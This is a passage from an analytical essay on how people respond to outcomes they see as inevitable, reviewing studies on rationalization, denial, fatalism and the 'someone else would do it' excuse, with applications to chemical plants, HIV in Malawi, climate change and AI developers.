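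*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered replication of this experiment that used the original texts and included 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

| What people read | What they then rated | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
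| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

The result held up in three of the four groups. The exception was people who read that a technology had few benefits, who lowered their opinion of its benefits but didn't think it was any riskier. If the same pattern applies to acceptance, someone who comes to like an unwanted outcome may also see it as safer, but someone who comes to dislike an outcome they can't have won't necessarily see it as more dangerous.

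Nobody in the experiment rated the technologies twice without reading a text in between, so some of the fall of 0.62 may be the kind of drift that Brehm corrected for in his study of household articles. A safer comparison is between the people who read about high benefits and those who read about low benefits. These groups ended up about 2.3 points apart on perceived benefit and 0.48 points apart on perceived risk, based on the coefficients in the published regressions, so an extra point of perceived benefit went with about a fifth of a point less perceived risk.

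This suggests that any effect of acceptance on perceived danger would be hard to detect. Suppose residents rate the plant one point better after hearing that it is certain. At the same ratio, they would rate its risk 0.2 points lower. If the standard deviation of the risk ratings is about 2 points, a researcher would need roughly 1,600 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Tankard and Paluck's whole experiment on gay marriage had about that many participants. If the ratings in the replication didn't drift at all, the ratio for good news alone would be closer to a half, and about 250 people per group would be enough.

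It also isn't clear that feelings caused the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment showed this, and that some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad". In the high-benefit text, readers were told that nuclear power already produces a substantial proportion of America's electricity, while in the low-benefit text they were told that it produces only a small percentage. Some readers of the high-benefit text may reasonably have concluded that a country wouldn't rely so heavily on something very dangerous.

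Both teams gave people reasons to think better of a technology, but neither varied how inevitable it seemed. Someone who rationalizes has learned only that the technology is coming. A favorable opinion might make a technology seem less risky however the person came to hold it. But a person who has reluctantly accepted nuclear power may not have the warm feeling toward it that the affect heuristic requires.

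### Students in unsafe dormitories

In the mid-1980s, a committee at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) warned that the next giant earthquake could kill almost 2,000 people on campus. It rated 25 buildings "poor" or "very poor", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2,000 at UCLA Could Perish in Quake, Study Shows*. Darrin Lehman, a psychologist, was about to move into an office in one of the worst buildings. He and his colleague Shelley Taylor decided to study how people were coping, and published their research in 1987.

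When they first asked around, a psychologist on the top floor of Lehman's building said he wasn't worried, because he would end up on top if the building collapsed. A man in the basement said he wasn't worried either, because the basement was the safest floor.

Lehman described their survey at a 1986 conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' account of his talk, *How Are We Going to Cope With the Big One?* (1986), the main sample was 120 students. Half lived in high-rise dormitories rated "very poor" and half in three-story wooden buildings rated "good". Seismologists had put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the Los Angeles Basin over the next 20 years at 90 percent. The students' average estimate was 63 percent. Most students in both kinds of building were only "a little" worried, and none had gathered basic supplies such as a flashlight, a radio and water.

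Lehman and Taylor concluded that people at risk from an earthquake ignored the danger or denied that it was serious, and did so more when the threat to them was greater. Lehman suggested that people see earthquakes as uncontrollable, so they manage their feelings instead of preparing. But he and Taylor stressed that students could still do quite a lot about how an earthquake would affect them, even though they couldn't stop it.

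A dormitory's construction has no effect on whether an earthquake happens, so students in the high-rises had no better reason to doubt the forecast than students in the wooden buildings. If the high-rise students doubted it more, they may well have been comforting themselves.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign students to buildings, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose 100 students worry easily and 100 don't. If 70 of the worriers and 30 of the others choose the wooden buildings, and the rest choose the high-rises, worriers will make up 70 percent of the residents in the wooden buildings and 30 percent in the high-rises. A survey would then find less concern in the more dangerous buildings even if nobody had denied anything. Students who moved in before they heard about the ratings couldn't have chosen a building for its safety, but calmer students might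 still have preferred a crowded high-rise for other reasons.

A low estimate isn't proof of denial either. Although 84 percent of the students knew about the earthquake report, only 5 percent had read it, and some may have had good reasons to distrust a precise forecast. No earthquake of magnitude 7 struck the Los Angeles Basin in the next 20 years. The Northridge earthquake of 1994 came closest, at 6.7. People who doubt experts aren't always deceiving themselves, though a single outcome can't show that the 90 percent forecast was wrong.

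The study also didn't vary inevitability, because both groups faced the same earthquake with the same probability. They differed in how badly it would probably hurt them, so the survey suggests, at most, that people deny a danger more when it would harm them more. To test whether certainty has the same effect, researchers would have to give students in the same building different forecasts of how likely an earthquake was, and ask how badly they thought one would damage the building.

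### Preferring not to know

People can also stay calm by not looking into a danger. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, mention a survey in which 71 percent of respondents worried about global warming, but nearly 40 percent couldn't identify a fossil fuel. Shepherd and Kay proposed that someone who worries about an issue she doesn't understand may avoid reading about it. Because the issue seems beyond her, she feels dependent on the government to handle it. She then comes to trust the government more, and avoids news that might undermine that trust.

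Their first two experiments tested the link between confusion and trust. In one, 48 Canadian students read either a simple or a technical description of two experimental energy sources. Those who read the technical description understood less but trusted the government more to manage the technology (6.31 out of 9, compared with 5.39). The other experiment found a similar difference among 46 students who read about a biofuel. Both samples are very small, and the p values for the main comparisons were all between .03 and .05, as we would expect from studies with low power.

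The next study, of 163 Americans, came closer to the question of inevitability. Everyone read that oil is finite and that the country will one day run out. Some read that the United States had about 240 years of recoverable oil left, and others that it had only 40. In the 40-year group, people who found energy policy more complicated were more likely to say they would rather not know how bad the situation was (β = 0.41). There was little sign of this in the 240-year group (β = 0.12), but the difference between the groups was barely significant (p = .05).

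Both groups read that the oil would run out, so the researchers varied how soon it would happen but not whether it would. They also asked people how complicated they found energy policy, but didn't vary how complicated it seemed. Some people may dislike both technical subjects and bad news.

Shepherd and Kay then studied 197 Americans in early 2011, when the country was still recovering from a recession. People read either a simple or a complex description of how the economy works, then rated how much they wanted to read each of several articles. Among those who felt most affected by the recession, the complex description reduced interest in articles with negative- or vague-sounding titles by about a third of a standard deviation. It didn't reliably affect their interest in articles that sounded positive.

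This selectivity matters because it can lower people's estimates of the danger, whereas avoiding all information would leave them unchanged. Suppose a resident of the plant town thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the plant is dangerous. Four inspectors write reports on it, two reassuring and two alarming. Each reassuring report is twice as likely if the plant is safe, and each alarming one is twice as likely if it is dangerous. If she reads all four, they cancel out and she should stay at 30 percent. If she reads only the reassuring ones and forgets that she skipped the others, her estimate falls to about 10 percent, even though she reasons correctly about everything she reads.

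The last experiment tested the whole sequence with 58 Canadians. Those who read the complex description of the economy ticked an average of 5.07 out of 18 things they thought they could do to get through the recession, compared with 7.23 among those who read the simple one. They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and wanted more to avoid economic news. But their average score for avoidance was only 3.12 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other group, so most people in both groups apparently still wanted to know what was happening.

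The researchers randomly assigned only the description, so they can't show that trust caused the avoidance. The complex text might have made people feel slow and tired of economics, which could lead them to avoid the news even if they didn't trust the government. None of the five studies measured how dangerous people thought a shortage or a recession was, and none varied inevitability.

This kind of avoidance is probably more common among the general public than among AI builders, because it begins with people feeling that they can't understand the subject. An engineer who understands an AI system is less likely to leave its safety to the government because the subject seems too hard. Someone who works on one part of the system might still leave the rest to colleagues, but Shepherd and Kay didn't study that kind of trust.

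### When certainty makes a danger feel worse

People may also become more afraid of a bad outcome when it seems certain. The election study tested rationalization against Elster and Loewenstein's account of dread, which starts from the idea that people suffer in advance from what they expect to happen. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham had already counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation as part of a person's well-being.

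*Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) builds this idea into a model of how people make choices over time. Standard models assume people care less about the future than about the present, which implies they will put off anything unpleasant. Loewenstein uses dread to explain why they often prefer to get it over with.

Suppose a dental operation would cause a patient 100 points of misery, and that she discounts the future by 1 percent a day. An operation 30 days from now then counts as only about 74 points, so she should wait. But if she also suffers 2 points a day from dread, waiting adds about 60 points and brings the total to 134, so she is better off having the operation today.

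If dread depends on how likely the operation seems, a patient who thinks she has a 50 percent chance of needing it might lose only 1 point a day. Learning that she certainly needs it would double her dread, although the operation would be no worse.

That distinction may explain why dread didn't show up in the election study. Kay and colleagues asked people how desirable a Bush or Gore presidency would be, not how they felt while waiting for the result. A Democrat could have thought slightly better of a Bush presidency as it became more likely and still have dreaded it. Dread may also give people a reason to rationalize, since deciding that an outcome won't be so bad would reduce their dread.

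Certainty could also make the affect heuristic work in the opposite direction. Efendic and colleagues note that early research found dread to be a major influence on how people perceive risks. If certainty makes residents dread the plant, and they judge its safety by how they feel about it, they should think it is more dangerous. Whether inevitability reduces concern therefore depends on whether the news makes people feel better or worse about the outcome, which the affect heuristic alone doesn't predict.

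Dread is one reason to take a danger more seriously when it is certain. Another is that people have more reason to prepare for a danger they think is inevitable, provided that preparing would help. Suppose an earthquake kit costs $50 and would be worth $200 to its owner in an earthquake. If the chance of an earthquake is 20 percent, the kit is worth $40 on average and she should save her money, but if the chance is 90 percent, it is worth $180 and she should buy it.

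In Shepherd and Kay's study of the recession, people who felt more affected by it were more interested in negative articles about it if they had read a simple description of the economy. This link disappeared among those who had read a complex description. Whether people face a danger or look away may therefore depend partly on whether they think they can understand it. The nurse in the plant town can read a list of chemicals and work out what to pack, but a neighbor who can't make sense of the list might put it in a drawer.

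## Fatalism: when risk seems too high to be worth reducing

The angler in the chemical plant town is aware of the danger and doesn't play it down, but he hasn't packed an evacuation bag because he doesn't think it would help. His answers to a questionnaire about how much people liked or feared the plant might look like those of the teacher who organizes blockades.

Persuading the angler to prepare would take a different message from the one that might work on the shopkeeper. A frightening safety report could shake the shopkeeper's good opinion of the plant, but the angler's opinion of it is already low. If the report made a leak seem even more likely, it might give him another reason not to prepare. People can reach his position through a mistake in logic or through correct arithmetic.

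### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers called this logical mistake the idle argument. The oldest surviving complete version is in Cicero's *De Fato* (On Fate), written in 44 BC and translated by H. Rackham in 1942. It concerns a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor.

1. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
2. If he is fated not to recover, he won't recover whether or not he calls one.
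3. He is fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

According to Cicero, the argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. He also points out that it doesn't need the word "fate". If "you will recover" has always been true, or has always been false, the rest follows as before. So people who don't believe in destiny also have to answer the argument if they think there are already facts about the future.

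Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher who believed that everything happens by fate, answered by distinguishing simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does, that is a simple fact. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that is a complex fact, because he can't have a son without sleeping with a woman. Similarly, Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Calling the doctor may be as much a part of the sick man's fate as recovering. Rackham translates the term for events linked in this way as "condestinate", and another English version uses "confatal".

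The mistake is in the first two steps. "He will recover" doesn't imply "he would recover whatever he did". Suppose 90 out of 100 patients recover if they call a doctor and 40 out of 100 recover if they don't. Every patient will either recover or not, but 50 more in every 100 recover if they call a doctor.

Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought this reply was careless. He argued that if prior causes produce everything, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. Since some things clearly are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. This is a serious objection to Chrysippus's view of fate, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound, because the medicine still works on the sick man's fever even if his decision has causes that go back centuries.

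Chrysippus's distinction helps show when people are right to believe that something is inevitable. They can be right about an earthquake but not, strictly, about the plant, because the authority can build it only if welders, drivers and inspectors turn up for work. Advanced AI is a complex fact in the same sense, because it can't arrive without the work of the people who build it, though whether one developer's refusal would change anything is a separate question.

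### When the arithmetic favors giving up

Economists have shown that people can become fatalistic without making any mistake in logic. Imagine a hospital porter who works on a ward where the patients have an incurable infection that causes no symptoms for a year. Each visit without a mask has a probability p of infecting him. His chance of escaping infection on one visit is 1 − p, and his chance of escaping it on n visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. His total risk after n visits is therefore

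1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One more visit can harm him only if he has escaped infection on all the earlier ones, so it adds

p(1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what this means for a porter who has already made ten visits.

| Risk per visit | Chance that he is already infected | What one more visit adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.90 percentage points |
| 5% | 40% | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.5 points |
| 30% | 97% | 0.85 points |
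| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 points |

Suppose a mask gives complete protection but is uncomfortable, so he wears one only if it lowers his risk by at least 1 percentage point. If he thinks the risk per visit is 1 percent, he won't wear it, because the ward seems safe. He will wear it at 5 or 10 percent, but not at 30 percent, because he would think he was almost certainly infected already. A supervisor who raised his estimate from 10 to 30 percent to frighten him into being careful would lead him to stop wearing the mask.

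One more visit adds the most to total risk when p = 1/(n + 1). This turning point is about 9 percent after ten earlier visits and about 1 percent after a hundred. People who have already taken a risk many times should therefore be easier to push into fatalism.

*Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) uses the same idea in a model of sexual behavior and HIV. Kerwin counts exposures since a person's last negative test, plus any future ones the person can't avoid, for example because a condom might break. Either kind can make someone feel doomed. He treats the number of sex acts as a continuous quantity, which gives a turning point of 1 − e^(−1/n), where n now includes every act. The turning point is 63 percent for one act, 22 percent for four, and 9.5 percent for ten, which is almost the same as the porter's turning point.

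Making a harm seem more serious affects people differently from making it seem more likely. If c is the harm infection would do to the porter, one more visit adds an expected harm of c × p(1 − p)ⁿ. Doubling c doubles that expected harm, so a worse disease always gives him more reason to be careful, and only a higher p can give him less. The angler's belief that a leak would be a catastrophe therefore can't explain why he does nothing.

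The formula assumes that the harm can happen only once. If the porter risked a stomach bug instead, which people can catch repeatedly, each visit would add the full p regardless of past infections. The same is true of the plant, because a second leak could poison people again.

The formula also works only if the exposures are independent. Suppose all ten visits were to the same patient, who has a 40 percent chance of being infectious and, if so, is certain to infect anyone who comes near. The porter's total risk would reach 40 percent on the first visit and stay there, instead of climbing above 99 percent by the tenth. He could then reasonably relax around that patient, but he would be wrong to think he was doomed, since visiting a new patient with the same chance of being infectious would add 24 percentage points to his total risk (0.6 × 0.4).

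If the porter tests negative, the ten earlier visits no longer add to his chance of being infected, so the next visit raises it by the full p. He should also lower his estimate of p, because if each visit carried a 50 percent risk, fewer than one person in a thousand would escape infection on all ten.

AI builders could apply the same arithmetic to a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose an executive thinks that four rival companies will each release a dangerous system whatever he does. If every release carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, his own company's release adds 8.2 percentage points to the total risk. If every release carries a 60 percent risk, his adds only 1.5 points, so the more dangerous he thinks the technology is, the less reason he has to hold back. But companies that use similar methods may fail for similar reasons, so their risks are unlikely to be independent.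 The result also depends on his assumption that the rivals will go ahead.

### Good news about HIV in Malawi

Kerwin tested his model in 2012 in the Zomba district of southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. The typical person thought one unprotected sex act with a randomly chosen partner carried a 40 percent chance of infection. Nearly half thought a single act with an infected partner was certain to transmit the virus. The true average is about 1 in 1,000. The textbooks for the secondary school HIV prevention course mentioned the transmission rate only once, in a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

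Kerwin randomly selected 70 villages, assigned half of them to receive information, and surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults. In the information villages, interviewers finished by telling people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 percent chance of catching HIV within a year. One to four months later, interviewers surveyed 1,292 of the participants again.

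Good news like this should make most people less careful, an effect economists call risk compensation. But people who had thought they were bound to catch HIV should become more careful, because they now see a chance of staying uninfected.

The information lowered people's estimates of the risk from an infected partner by nearly 40 percentage points, both for a single act and for a year. On average, it increased the amount of sex people reported for the previous week by about 11 percent. Kerwin then divided the participants into ten groups by how risky they had originally thought it was to have sex with a random partner. The information increased sexual activity by an average of about 15 percent in the nine lower groups, but reduced it by about 49 percent in the group with the highest estimates (p = .001).

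Within that top group, the reduction was larger among people who had been more sexually active before the experiment. This is what the model predicts if past exposures made them feel doomed, although the difference was only just significant (p = .045). People in the top group also became about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had taken an HIV test. That makes sense, because people learn little from a test if they are sure they are infected, and much more once they begin to doubt it. But self-reports of testing are unreliable. Kerwin cites another study in which self-reported testing rates in the district were more than four times those in official records.

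Kerwin also cites a 2015 study by Erick Gong that supports a central step in the argument. People who learned from a test that they had HIV had more unprotected sex. Among people who had thought they were probably infected, those who learned they weren't had less unprotected sex.

### How much depends on 112 people

The top group had only 112 members, split unevenly between the two kinds of village. An average number of sex acts has to be a whole number of acts divided by a whole number of people, and the averages Kerwin reports fit 69 people in the control villages and 43 in the information villages.

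The imbalance may be partly because Kerwin surveyed the control villages first. By the time the interviewers reached the information villages, they knew the true risk, and this led people there to give lower estimates. The 43 who still gave very high estimates may have held firmer beliefs than the 69 in the control villages. Kerwin reports that his findings still hold when he corrects for this.

Nearly half of the gap in the top group comes from a change in the control villages. This group's average fell from 1.72 sex acts a week to 0.93 in the information villages, and rose from 1.91 to 2.59 in the control villages, where nobody was given the information. Kerwin considers this rise consistent with fatalism, but people in the control villages were presumably just as fatalistic at the first survey, so it's unclear why they would have become less careful afterward. Some of the rise may be due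 to chance, in which case the true effect of the information is smaller than 49 percent.

Other checks are more reassuring. A simpler analysis used nearly the whole sample and assumed that the effect changes steadily with people's original beliefs. Here too, the information increased sexual activity among people with low estimates of the risk and reduced it among people with very high ones. Kerwin's registry entry dates from 2020, eight years after the fieldwork, so it can't serve as preregistration. But he had already described the prediction in a 2012 working paper, which used the same main measures of risk beliefs and sexual activity.

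The exact formula fits the study's results less well than the general idea does. People in the study had sex about 1.7 times a week, or seven times a month. The turning point for seven acts is about 13 percent, far below the typical person's estimate of 40 percent. The information lowered such estimates by about 18 points on average. After seven acts, a fall from 40 to 22 percent should raise the perceived risk added by one more act from 1.1 to 3.9 points. The formula therefore predicts that the typical person would become more cautious, but only people with estimates above about 80 percent did.

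This may be because about four in five participants were married. Repeated sex with one spouse is like the porter's repeated visits to one patient, so the assumption of independence fails. Kerwin suggests another explanation, based on research into how people think about chemicals. People may believe they are safe up to a certain number of exposures and doomed after that, without calculating anything in between.

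It is also unclear whether people felt doomed because of what they had already done or what they expected to happen. An earlier version of the paper (Kerwin, 2018) described fatalism as stronger among people who thought they might already have HIV. In the 2022 version, the difference is in the same direction but could easily be chance (p = .31). Kerwin concludes that people were mostly reacting to future exposures they felt they couldn't avoid, but this is uncertain because only 43 people in the top group thought they might be infected.

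Another experiment in Malawi shows that a change in behavior isn't enough to identify fatalism. People in poor countries are often too pessimistic about how long they will live. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* reports that people aged 45 and over who were given information about mortality risks were less likely to have risky sex a year later.

They changed mainly because they now expected people with HIV to live longer, which made a new partner more likely to be infected, rather than because good news had made them less fatalistic. The longer-survival explanation doesn't work for Kerwin's experiment, because his participants came to think HIV was less common.

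### Telling people that COVID-19 is more infectious

Kerwin made a danger look smaller, but Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also tested what happens when a danger looks larger. In their online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, one group saw experts' highest estimate of how infectious the virus was, another saw the lowest, and a third served as a control. According to Kerwin, making people think the virus was more contagious reduced their stated willingness to keep their distance from others.

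If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 1,200 people. Comparing two groups that large gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations, so this result is less likely than Kerwin's to depend on a few unusual people. But people in this study only said how willing they were to keep their distance, whereas Kerwin asked participants what they had recently done.

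The experiment also didn't show the pattern that Kerwin's model predicts, in which people with low estimates become more careful when a danger looks larger and only those with high estimates give up. People may therefore have given up for a different reason. Someone who thinks the virus can drift across a whole supermarket may see no point in standing six feet from the next customer, even if she doesn't think she is already infected or bound to be. Unlike the porter, who gives up because earlier visits have probably already infected him, she gives up because she thinks the precaution doesn't work.

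The two kinds of fatalist need different information. The shopper might change her mind if she learned how much keeping her distance reduces the risk. The porter already believes that his mask works, so he needs a reason to think he may still be healthy.

Even people who were certain to catch COVID-19 had good reasons to put it off. In April 2020, hospitals were overcrowded and there was no vaccine, so catching the virus then was usually more dangerous than catching it two years later. The formula for repeated exposures ignores timing, so it makes fatalism about COVID-19 look more reasonable than it was.

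### What surveys can and can't show

For *Risk Perceptions and Private Protective Behaviors* (2022), Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues surveyed people about their risk beliefs during the pandemic. Respondents greatly overestimated how dangerous economic activities were, but had a fairly accurate idea of who was at higher or lower risk. Their beliefs also predicted how their economic activity changed.

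A survey like this can't show that the beliefs caused the changes. For example, someone who dislikes crowds may overestimate the risk and would have stayed at home anyway. Having to go to work may lead a cashier to decide that the risk is low, in which case her behavior has changed her belief.

Fatalism is even harder to identify from a survey. Suppose smokers who think it is too late to avoid lung cancer turn out to be the least likely to quit. The belief may discourage them from trying. But the heaviest smokers have the most reason to think it's too late, and they probably also find it hardest to quit. A smoker who doesn't want to quit may also adopt the belief to rationalize his smoking, even though he still thinks cancer is terrible.

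Surveys can still suggest hypotheses to test. In the 2012 working paper, Kerwin found a U-shaped pattern in another part of southern Malawi, where people with either very low or very high estimates of the risk had more sex than people in between. Ordinary caution can't easily explain why people with very high estimates had more sex. But they may differ from others in many ways, so he needed an experiment that changed what people believed.

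Surveying the same people several times would also help show which came first. If smokers usually decided it was too late before they gave up trying to quit, the belief would be a more plausible cause of giving up. If they decided this only after several failed attempts, the belief would look more like a result of those failures.

### Earthquakes and climate change

People can also be fatalistic about dangers to which the formula for repeated exposures doesn't apply. Because nobody can stop an earthquake, people can easily conclude that nobody can prevent the damage, which is the idle argument with the earthquake in place of fate.

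The psychologist John McClure and his colleagues found that explaining why some buildings survive earthquakes made people less fatalistic about the damage. Chrysippus's distinction suggests why. A photograph of a ruined street makes the damage look like a simple fact, produced by the earthquake alone. If the caption explains that one house survived because its owner had bolted it to its foundation, readers can see that the damage required both a strong earthquake and a weak building.

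Readers of this kind of message can go on thinking that a deadly earthquake is certain and still decide to strengthen their homes. The message might do less for the students in unsafe dormitories at UCLA if they were denying the danger rather than having given up on doing anything about it. People who accept that good construction saves buildings may still never hire a builder, so researchers should check what people do as well as what they believe.

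Climate fatalism is the belief that it is too late to do anything useful about global warming. Some further warming may well be unavoidable, but the harm increases with the amount of warming. Suppose it grows with the square of the warming, as some economic models assume. Going from 1.9 to 2.0 degrees then adds 0.39 units of harm (2.0² − 1.9²), and going from 2.9 to 3.0 degrees adds 0.59. Each extra tenth of a degree would matter more than the one before, whereas each of the porter's extra visits matters less. People who think the world has already missed one target would therefore have a stronger reason to care about the next.

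The irreversible collapse of an ice sheet is an exception, because it can happen only once. Someone who thinks the collapse is already certain has no reason to cut emissions to save that ice sheet, but still has good reason to cut them to protect harvests, coastlines and other ice sheets.

A survey showing that climate fatalists do less to reduce their emissions would have the same problem as the survey of smokers. A man who flies every month may have stopped worrying about his flights because he thinks it's too late, or he may have decided it's too late because he likes to fly. To test whether the belief changes what people do, researchers could tell all participants that the world will certainly pass a particular temperature, then tell a randomly chosen half how much harm each further tenth of a degree would do. If that half gave more of their own money to a project that cuts emissions,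 it would suggest that the others had held back partly because they thought it was too late to prevent any harm.

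## When the person helps bring the outcome about

The welder in the chemical plant town took a job on the site, and he tells his neighbors that if he hadn't, someone else would have. Unlike the shopkeeper and the angler, he is helping to build the plant he calls inevitable. The voters, students and drivers in the classic experiments had almost no influence over the outcomes they judged.

The welder also has a choice to justify, because he chose his job. Brehm's students changed their ratings of articles they had chosen but not of gifts. The welder can defend his choice by deciding that the plant is good or that his choice made no difference. If he decides it made no difference, he can go on disliking the plant as much as before.

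The replacement excuse combines a factual claim, that the plant would be built without him, with a moral claim, that he therefore does nothing wrong by helping. The moral claim can be false even if the factual one is true. He may also believe the factual claim only because he wants to believe the moral one.

### Mice, money and groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when their own choice probably doesn't matter. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, 10 euros each to agree to the killing of healthy young mice, after showing them a video of mice being gassed. Of these people, 124 decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that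 would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterward.)

Among people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups (p = .04). Every group included at least one person who took it, so all the groups' mice died.

A person is pivotal when the outcome depends on their choice. Someone deciding alone is always pivotal, but a group member is pivotal only if the other seven all refuse the money. Falk and colleagues expected most people to take this into account. If a student thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the others will all refuse, he should refuse only if the deaths of the mice matter to him more than twice as much as the 10 euros. If he thinks the chance is 10 percent, the deaths have to matter more than ten times as much.

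Consistent with this idea, people who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often (a rank correlation of −.54). But their beliefs about the group may not have caused their choices, because people often assume that others are like them. A student who refuses because she loves animals may also expect the others to refuse.

The second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 percent took 10 euros for themselves instead of letting the charity have 15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a donation of 120 euros, 58.3 percent took the money (p = .004). Everyone in the groups then learned whether anyone had destroyed the first donation, which someone had in every group, and chose again. Selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people who decided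 alone a second time.

The second round also provides better evidence that beliefs matter. When a person's estimate of their chance of being pivotal fell by 25 points between rounds, they became about 10 points more likely to take the money. A lasting fondness for children's charities can't explain that change.

An earlier experiment by Falk and Szech had suggested that trading in a market makes people more willing to kill mice. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated its main result but found that the cause was repeated play rather than the market. Their criticism doesn't apply to the group experiments, because people in the first round had decided only once, whether alone or in a group.

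It is less clear that people in the groups were making excuses. Given how often others took the money, the chance that all seven others would refuse was 0.417⁷, or about 0.22 percent. A participant who refused 10 euros gained the charity only about 26 cents on average (0.0022 × 120). Taking the money and donating it would have done far more good, so someone who planned to do that had a sound reason to take it. Someone who kept it could truthfully say that refusing would have achieved very little, but that doesn't explain why he should have the money instead of the children.

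### When a social norm forbids it

People may find it easier to excuse some acts than others on the grounds that someone else would do them anyway. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments on what people do when a competitor might make a deal that they turn down for ethical reasons. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people didn't use this excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could take their place.

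A pharmacist who knowingly sold poison to a murderer would get little comfort from the thought that the murderer could have bought it across the street. But a landlord who isn't sure whether it is wrong to rent to a betting shop might be swayed by the thought that the shop could open in the empty building next door instead. Killing a mouse for 10 euros is apparently closer to the landlord's case, since nearly half the people who decided alone agreed to do it.

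The published article makes only the weaker claim that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. This caution seems right, because acts that a norm forbids usually differ from other acts in other ways too. For example, they often do more harm, so people may refuse because of the harm rather than the norm.

If the pattern holds, "a rival would have done it too" should be easier for AI builders to use as an excuse for developing a powerful system, which is legal and widely admired, than for faking a safety test. An engineer who defended a faked test that way would sound absurd.

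A norm doesn't always prevent the act, though. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped Enron hide massive losses, later said that if he had refused, the company would have "found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

### Arguing for higher tuition

The welder might also come to like the plant because he is building it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, liking it would relieve the discomfort of working on something he opposes. Researchers often test the theory by asking students to write in favor of something they oppose. They remind some students that they are free to refuse and simply tell others to start. If the theory is right, students who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't say that the experimenter made them write it.

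Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this test in 39 laboratories for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), using data from 3,822 of the 4,898 students they recruited. They based their version on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. At most of the universities, students wrote arguments for raising tuition and believed that a committee would read them before making its recommendation.

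The students who heard that they could refuse did feel freer (6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44). But they were no more favorable to the increase afterward, averaging 2.60 out of 9 compared with 2.66. The estimated effect of free choice was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, which leaves room for only a tiny effect in the predicted direction. (This is the result that Sleegers et al. defended.)

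Another group of students, who wrote about other policies, averaged 2.14. So writing in favor of higher tuition did make students more favorable to it, by about 0.26 standard deviations. It also made them feel more conflicted. But the students who felt most conflicted ended up liking the increase least, so it doesn't look as if they changed their minds to relieve the conflict. (Those who already hated the idea would naturally find the task more unpleasant.) Students may simply have persuaded themselves, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise tuition may come up with a good one.

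Even the students who wrote about other policies had become more favorable to higher tuition, by 0.47 points since a survey at least a week earlier. Those who argued for the increase moved by about 1 point. Everyone had read that the university was considering a substantial increase, so some of the shift among students who wrote about other policies may be anticipatory rationalization. But students had started at about 1.6 on a scale that begins at 1, so the shift may simply reflect that their ratings had little room to move except upward.

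The welder may therefore come to like the plant by rehearsing arguments for it, whether or not he felt free to turn the job down. An AI builder who spends her days telling customers and recruits why her company's work is valuable is in a similar position. But five minutes of writing is a poor test of what happens over years in a job. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people have much more to justify.

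### Deciding afterward that it was bound to happen

The welder may have taken the job for the pay and only later decided that nobody could stop the plant. In that case, his belief would be a result of his choice rather than a reason for it.

After a disappointment, people sometimes decide that a better result was never likely, which makes the disappointing one seem almost inevitable and easier to accept. Tykocinski (2001), in *I never had a chance*, called this retroactive pessimism. She found it when people imagined a disappointment, and also when they rated the candidates' chances before and after an Israeli election for prime minister.

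Wann, Grieve and colleagues (2008), in *Use of Retroactive Pessimism as a Method of Coping with Identity Threat*, looked for the same effect in 136 students at two universities with rival basketball teams. The students rated each team's chances of winning from 1 to 9 a few days before a game, then rated what the chances had really been a few days after it. The home team won 83–72.

| | Winning team's chances, before and after | Losing team's chances, before and after |
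|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the winning team | 5.57, then 5.96 | 5.17, then 4.57 |
| Supporters of the losing team | 4.31, then 5.63 | 6.21, then 5.02 |

Supporters of the losing team changed their ratings more, and those who changed them more tended to be less happy with the result (r = −.37). Committed supporters of the losing team also raised their rating of the winners' chances more than casual supporters did.

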